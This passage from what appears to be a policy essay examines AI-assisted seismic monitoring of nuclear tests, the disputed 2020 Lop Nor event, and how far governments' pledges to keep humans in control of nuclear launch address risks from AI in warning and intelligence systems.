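| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
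| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| All, including 74 of unknown magnitude | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA reduced the number of missed events from about 252 to 96 without increasing the number of false ones. The improvement was largest for small events, which matter most in the search for secret tests, though the group of smallest events had only 36. The analysts' list was itself incomplete. It contained 3% of the 132 events in the continental United States that a denser network had recorded, while NET-VISA found 14%.

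The data centre's own three-month trial in 2012 showed a smaller improvement. By the centre's criteria, the older software missed 1,977 of 7,898 events and NET-VISA missed 1,084, a reduction of 45% rather than about 60%. About half of the events each program reported matched nothing in the analysts' final list, so people still had to check the results.

By 2017 the UN had proposed NET-VISA as the replacement for the older software, according to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017). Analysts have used it since January 2018, but only to look for events that the older software had missed. In 2025 a CTBTO working group approved NET-VISA's event list as the new starting point for the analysts' work, the CTBTO reports. It is unclear whether the switch has taken place.

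The program rates events as more likely where earthquakes have happened before, so it might miss a nuclear test in a quiet region. In a later check on North Korea's 2013 test, the unusual location lowered the program's score for the event by only 12.7, to 821.5. But a faint event that Arora and colleagues gave as an example, which only three stations had detected, scored just 16. For an event like that, an unusual location could determine whether the program reported it.

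### Training software to recognise explosions

Other researchers are training software to judge whether an event was an explosion, which NET-VISA does not do. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) used seven algorithms to sort a set of recordings into seven classes, including nuclear explosions, chemical explosions and collapses. Two other classes were "felt" and "damaging" earthquakes, which differ partly in how close they were to people. Overall accuracy on such a task would therefore be a poor measure of how well the software separates a small nuclear test from a small earthquake.

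*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) covers the Pacific Northwest of the United States. A model that does well there may have learned the features of local rock and mine blasts, and might do worse at a test site in Asia.

Nuclear tests are too rare to provide many examples for training a classifier. Fewer than a dozen have taken place since 1996, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The analysts in Vienna recorded about 43,000 events in 2013, so a classifier that mistook one harmless event in 1,000 for a test would produce about 43 false alarms a year.

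Chemical explosions can provide more examples. The United States set one off underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). It imitated a decoupled test, in which a state explodes a bomb inside a large underground chamber to weaken the shock waves that reach the surrounding rock (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Because researchers know what caused the signal, it is useful for checking a classifier. But this was a single explosion, and one in a cavity in different rock might produce a different signal.

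### How better monitoring could lower the risk

In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first. AP reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had warned of a spiral that might never stop. New tests would help states develop new warheads, and rivals might respond with tests and warheads of their own.

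Good monitoring makes this less likely. A government that mistakes a mine blast for a test can compare its evidence with data from a body no single country controls. A government considering a secret test has to expect exposure, and one that trusts the network can refrain from testing without fearing that its rivals are secretly getting ahead. Hrvoje Tkalčić, who directs a monitoring station in Australia, argues in Zimo's *Australski stručnjak upozorava svijet* that the great powers' restraint since the 1990s depended both on trust and on the belief that the network would detect any significant explosion and the world would hear of it.

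The network detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea announced those. Nobody can count the secret tests that fear of detection has prevented. The US Senate gave the difficulty of monitoring as one of its main reasons for rejecting the treaty in 1999, and Arora and colleagues hoped that better software would help bring it into force. More than a decade later, the United States still has not ratified it, so doubts about monitoring were probably not the only obstacle.

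Better detection could increase suspicion if identification does not improve as quickly. A network that can detect events one magnitude unit smaller will find about ten times as many, and the causes of the smaller events will be harder to determine. Any of these near a known test site could become the basis for an accusation of nuclear testing.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site 720 kilometres away. He said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that Thomas DiNanno, another senior US official, said China had used decoupling to hide the test. China denied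 testing and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

Floyd confirmed part of the American account, saying that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. But he said the network could detect events consistent with nuclear explosions of 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and these two were far below that level. Nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. Months earlier, in a statement carried by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, he had said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere". His later, more cautious statement more accurately describes what the network can do with very small tests.

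The data therefore showed that the ground shook, when it shook and roughly how strongly, but not whether the cause was a test. The claim of decoupling makes that harder to determine, because a harmless tremor and a much larger explosion in a cavity could produce the same faint signal. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, but other governments cannot check his conclusion unless they can see those data too.

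With such weak evidence, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the signal is five times as likely if China carried out a test as if it did not. Someone who thought the chance of a test was 50% should then raise that estimate to 83%, while someone who thought it was 1% should raise it only to about 5%.

NET-VISA might help find such events. In the 2009 data, it detected a small one in western China from the signals of three stations, including the Kazakh station in the 2026 dispute. The older software and the analysts had both missed it, but a regional list confirmed it. To judge the cause, analysts would need to compare the signals with those of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the same area. The CTBTO is preparing software for such comparisons.

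Inspectors on the ground could look for stronger evidence, such as radioactive gas, if they arrived within weeks. But the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. In late 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to Elena Chernenko's interview with Floyd, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

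### Who can check the evidence

The CTBTO gives its data to the states that have signed the treaty, and they decide for themselves whether a country has carried out a nuclear test. A program's conclusion is therefore useful only if a suspicious government, or an accused one, can examine the reasons for it. NET-VISA makes this easier because its assumptions are explicit and its score for an event breaks down into a contribution from each arrival, so a sceptic can dispute a particular station's reading. If a neural network gave an 87% chance that an event was an explosion but no reasons, an accused state could blame the figure on biased training data, and its accuser might have no convincing reply.

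Access to the data is uneven. India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons but have not signed the treaty. Until recently, many signatories could make little use of the data. Since 2022, 17 of them have set up or revived a national data centre under a CTBTO programme, and 19 have received equipment. The United States can add information from its own intelligence services, which few other countries can match. Russia, however, still sends data from its 32 facilities despite withdrawing its ratification. Floyd told Chernenko that all 188 signatories can use the network's data.

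Independent scientists could help settle disputes, but few have access. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had 28 active research contracts, covering 60 users in 13 countries. The work can also be dangerous. China has accused the American seismologist Youlin Chen of espionage, and he could face life in prison or the death penalty, according to Novak (2026), in *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini*.

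States can also use the same skills to find targets. Arora and colleagues note that matching arrivals to events resembles the problem of tracking several moving targets at once. A navy could use similar mathematics to pick out a submarine from faint and mostly false signals, much as an army could use image recognition to search for mobile launchers. The CTBTO's network is a poor tool for this because it has only 11 hydroacoustic stations for all the world's oceans and its members share the data. A navy would have more sensors and keep its results secret, so the same methods could make a rival more afraid of losing its submarines.

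## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, and what it leaves out

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have said that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. This promise addresses the best-known first-order risk, a machine starting a nuclear war on its own. It does much less to reduce higher-order risks, because in most of those a person still makes the decision, but with bad information or under pressure.

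### How the pledge developed

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised that people would control, and take part in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) quotes similar promises that Britain and the United States made separately in 2022. Britain said humans would keep political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, and the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop".

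The word "informing" in the 2022 promise could extend it to early warning and intelligence, because both inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. But no government has fully explained which actions it considers critical, according to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement brought in China, but its wording is narrower because it covers only the decision. A president who personally orders a launch complies with it even if software produced everything he read beforehand.

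The United States also sought wider support for the 2022 sentence by including it in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023. It had dropped the sentence by November, when it was asking other countries to sign. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that a rule about human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) notes that similar language returned in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Pakistan signed the Blueprint.

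Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch by October 2025. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", which leaves open whether Russia would do so if the technology improved.

### The votes at the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems would not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble mentions hallucinations, automation bias and shorter decision times, so its drafters knew that a person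 could be misled. But the demand applies only to NC3, which the resolution does not define. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition includes monitoring the situation. The two governments could therefore accept the same text and apply it to different systems.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine votes against it came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of these governments had made nearly the same promise in 2022, which the resolution quotes. Their votes do not show that they have abandoned the promise, because they may have objected to a demand from other states or to the resolution's call for total nuclear disarmament.

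The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a General Assembly committee approved 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution led to an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

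The next NPT review conference could have extended the pledge to all the treaty's members, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They explicitly warned about AI in early-warning systems, which neither the 2022 paper nor the General Assembly's resolution does. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

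In 2023, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Like the Biden–Xi statement, the bill covered the launch but not the information that leads to it.

### Human decisions that the pledge does not protect

People made the important choices in the 2026 Chinese ship episode. An analyst distributed the chatbot's false finding, and commanders prepared to board the ship. Nobody was considering nuclear weapons, so no version of the pledge applied. But suppose a president in a crisis had received a similar report that China was dispersing its missiles. The 2022 wording might cover that report, because it would inform a nuclear decision. The government could still say it had kept its promise, since a human analyst had read the chatbot's answer and chosen to pass it on.

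A president would have even less chance of finding an error in missile warning. Two warning programs trained on the same flawed simulations could report the same false attack even if they used different sensors. Lin describes a chain of software that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader is in the loop, but has no evidence except what the software provides. It is unclear whether governments that promise a human in the loop also mean that people will assess the warning.

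Lin thinks an AI that merged all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the American false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape imitates everything the sensors would detect. This is less certain than he suggests, because other warning systems detected no launches. An AI connected directly to those sensors might have found the error, but one that received only the simulated data could not have. Catching such an error depends on whether the software, or the person checking it, has a source of evidence that the error has not affected.

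A leader who fears losing his second-strike capability may have accurate information and full control. If an enemy's satellites and software can find most of his mobile launchers, he may decide to fire his missiles before they are destroyed. The enemy has not broken the pledge either, since its search tools do not launch anything. The pledge could still help, because a frightened government might consider letting a machine order retaliation, and a firm promise of human control would rule that out. North Korea, one of the states that Horowitz thinks might find automation tempting, has made no such promise.

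An AI attack on a satellite can also lead to nuclear war without breaking the pledge. Lin imagines an AI with authority to carry out non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the satellites also serve nuclear forces, the victim may see the attack as a strategic threat, even though neither side has put AI into nuclear command and a human leader would choose the response. The US rules for autonomous conventional weapons require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a lower standard than the one for nuclear weapons, according to Su and colleagues. So the stricter standard would apply only after the attack that caused the crisis.

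### Avin and Amadae's wider restrictions

Avin and Amadae propose that governments use their procurement rules to keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command and nuclear ISR, the surveillance and intelligence systems that serve nuclear forces. The case for exclusion is stronger the closer a system is to a critical decision. Nuclear ISR would rely on backup sensors that detect different physical phenomena, and would use no outside contractors. If someone attacked it, operators would disconnect the affected part from other systems and switch to a backup.

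They would either severely restrict machine learning in conventional ISR or, at a minimum, require a full risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis. But their table of proposals adds a stricter rule: "If entangled, treat as nuclear." An American satellite that warned of nuclear missiles and also guided defences against conventional ones would count as nuclear, so the United States would have to keep machine learning out of it. The country could still use machine learning to watch for intruders in conventional ISR, supply chains and public infrastructure.

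This would prevent the correlated warning error, at least where machine learning was the cause. It would do less in the case of the Chinese ship, because the analyst who used a chatbot to read a cargo list was not working with a nuclear system. Under the minimum rule, the military would only have had to assess the risk beforehand. An adversary would also still fear losing its launchers, unless the restrictions extended to the conventional surveillance used to find them. Avin and Amadae propose the restrictions mainly to protect a state from weaknesses in its own software, so a state whose search tools worked well would have less reason to give them up.

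Avin and Amadae also want an international norm under which states agree not to hack each other's nuclear systems, including surveillance systems, or run influence campaigns against the people who operate them. They argue that the United States benefits when Russia's systems are secure, because it could lose more than anyone if a fault or an intruder disrupted Russia's nuclear command. They therefore suggest that even rivals share defensive techniques.

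They reject the alternative of threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, a threat they find in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review. Deterrence has not worked well against spying and other covert action, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out. Adding a reason to use nuclear weapons would also make it possible to use them by mistake in a new way. These are good arguments against the threat, but uncertainty about the attacker also weakens the norm, because a government that expects to remain unidentified has less reason to obey it. The norm also would not cover a missile or drone attack on a satellite or radar.

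### Fail-safe reviews and rules of conduct

A government could start by finding out where AI already affects its nuclear decisions. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, called for every nuclear-armed state to do this through fail-safe reviews (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*). A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States began one in 2022. The organisation argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier safety work, including the assumptions that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

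For peripheral systems, reviewers could start with the briefing a president would receive and trace each statement back to its source. They would record where software had selected, translated or summarised the evidence, then plant errors to see whether anyone caught them. Shanahan similarly recommends mapping AI's possible influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Reviewers could also check whether two warning models tend to fail at the same time.

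A state can do all this in secret and without an adversary's consent. But a secret review will not reassure an adversary that fears for its submarines. A review can also go out of date quickly, since a supplier may replace a model many times before the next one. A sensible rule would require new tests after each major update.

SIPRI's proposals are better suited to fears between states. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed governments tell each other which features of AI systems they find most destabilising. They also suggest limits on behaviour instead of technology, modelled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement aimed to prevent incidents at sea, and the 1989 agreement dealt with dangerous military activities near the other side's forces.

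Two recent events show what such rules might cover. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI that processed sonar data to track Chinese submarines. In May 2024 a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors that quickly identify targets, took images of the US Navy base at Norfolk, Virginia. States are unlikely to ban all such surveillance, but they might agree to keep underwater drones a certain distance from missile submarines, or not to use drones against nuclear infrastructure. The distance rule would be hard to enforce, because a navy that complained about a drone would reveal where its submarine was. Closing certain areas to the drones would avoid this problem.

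Other useful measures do not involve AI. Avin and Amadae recommend procedures that give leaders more time to decide. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable missile silos would have less need to launch on warning, although he does not say whether the United States should give up its silos. More time would help a leader facing a false report or false alarm, whatever its cause. But Su and colleagues find that states with plans to launch on warning or under attack seem to be holding to them more firmly.

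### Lin's criteria for safer uses

Lin would judge each use of AI separately instead of banning it from whole classes of systems. He considers a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

- The stakes are low and mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are already developing something similar for civilian customers, so there is experience to learn from.
- People have enough time to review the output.
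- Someone can compare the output with a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails or someone switches it off.
- Some independent means exists to limit the worst consequences of a failure.

He does not combine these into a single score, because they measure different things. Applied to some of the uses in earlier sections, four of the criteria would give roughly these results:

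| Use of AI | Cost of a mistake | Time for review | Clear right answer | Works without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which aircraft parts will fail | Usually small | Days | Yes | Yes |
| Listing seismic events for analysts | Usually small | Days | Often | Yes |
| Drafting an intelligence report | Small to very large | Hours or days | Sometimes | Yes |
| Recommending a response in a nuclear crisis | Possibly catastrophic | Minutes to days | No | Yes |
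| Merging all missile-warning data into one score | Possibly catastrophic | Minutes | Yes, but often too late | Only if people can still see the separate readings |

Applying the criteria would have revealed some of the danger in the ship report. The analyst had time to check the chatbot's answer against the original intelligence, but the stakes rose when the finding became the reason for an armed boarding. An organisation would therefore have to reassess an AI application whenever somebody used its output for a new purpose.

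The criteria are less useful for judging software that is dangerous because an adversary fears it. Software that searches peacetime satellite images for Chinese missile launchers could meet nearly all the criteria, because analysts have weeks to review its output, similar commercial software exists, and the satellites still work without it. But China would worry more if the software worked well than if it failed. Lin treats this danger separately and doubts that international agreements can reduce it.

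### Objections to wider limits

Armed forces already use AI so widely in surveillance that a general ban would come too late. Israel's military used it to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), and the Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in the war against Iran. No army is likely to give up such tools in the middle of a war. This objection to a ban is weaker for the systems closest to nuclear decisions, such as missile-warning satellites. The United States has only a few of these satellites and is now replacing them, so it can still choose what software they will use.

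Limits on software are also very hard to verify. Lin explains that satellites could count missile silos and observe submarines under construction, but they cannot see what a program does. On-site inspectors would do little better, because they would have to examine the code actually running, and its owner could disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that nobody could verify an agreement to limit military AI, and that states should not rely on one.

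The difficulty of verification is a strong argument against a treaty on search software, since each side would gain by cheating. It is a weaker argument against Avin and Amadae's restrictions on a state's own warning systems, because a government benefits from avoiding a dangerous weakness even if its rival does not avoid it. Rules about where drones may go are easier to check than rules about their code. The objection also applies to the pledge, since Saltini notes that there is no simple way to confirm that humans would have the final say. The difficulty of verification is therefore no reason to prefer the pledge to a broader promise of the same kind.

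A state that lists its shared systems may also be giving its enemies a list of targets. The rule to treat these systems as nuclear does not require publishing the list, because only the owner has to follow it. A ban on cyber operations is harder, because attackers cannot deliberately avoid a network if they do not know it has a nuclear role. Governments could name broad classes of equipment with well-known roles, such as early-warning satellites and large warning radars. But the ban would not cover secret networks, and a state might call ordinary military systems nuclear to protect them. Naming a system would not guarantee its safety either, since Ukraine attacked the Russian radars even though it could have known what they were for.

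The most serious objection is that banning machine learning could also prevent gains in safety. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons Ahead* (Karim, 2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warns that AI could leave less time for deliberation, but accepts that it might also identify threats more accurately. Lin adds that AI could resolve conflicting warning signals faster and help identify people who should not have access to nuclear weapons, with humans reviewing each case.

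One compromise would be to use machine learning to identify false alarms but not to raise alarms. Suppose the warning system in the earlier example, which detects 99% of attacks, is paired with a separate program that correctly dismisses 90% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1% of real ones. False alarms would fall by 90%, while the share of attacks detected would fall only from 99% to about 98%. The program could not start a war by reporting a nonexistent attack. An enemy might trick it into dismissing a real one, so people should still see every alarm, along with the program's assessment. This arrangement is safest for a country that can still retaliate after missing a warning.

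### The case for a narrow promise

An advantage of a narrow pledge is that governments may agree to it. China and the United States agreed on one sentence about nuclear decisions in 2024, while countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. In November 2026 they extended those talks for two years, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any one of the 128 countries in that forum can block a decision. A proposal that also required countries to remove machine learning from their surveillance systems would face still more resistance.

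The pledge also asks little of governments, because leaders have their own reasons to want control of their nuclear weapons and can keep the pledge without giving up satellites or intelligence software. This makes it more credible than its lack of verification would suggest. It would matter most if the states outside it joined, especially those that worry about losing their leaders or weapons in a first strike. Shanahan considers automated launch authority one of the gravest risks and one of the easiest to prohibit, and he defends the Biden–Xi statement as a beginning.

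Governments may mistake the pledge for a sufficient safeguard. Su and colleagues cite experts who think such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them. A government could publicise its promise about the launch decision while giving commanders unreliable software for every step before it.

The United States, Britain and France could reduce this danger without a new treaty by explaining what they meant by "informing" in 2022. They could say, for example, that a trained person will compare every missile warning with the original sensor readings before the warning reaches the national leader, and that the leader will know which parts of a briefing were produced by software. China could then adopt the same definition. No country could verify that the others followed it, but each could train its own crews to follow it and test them in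 exercises.
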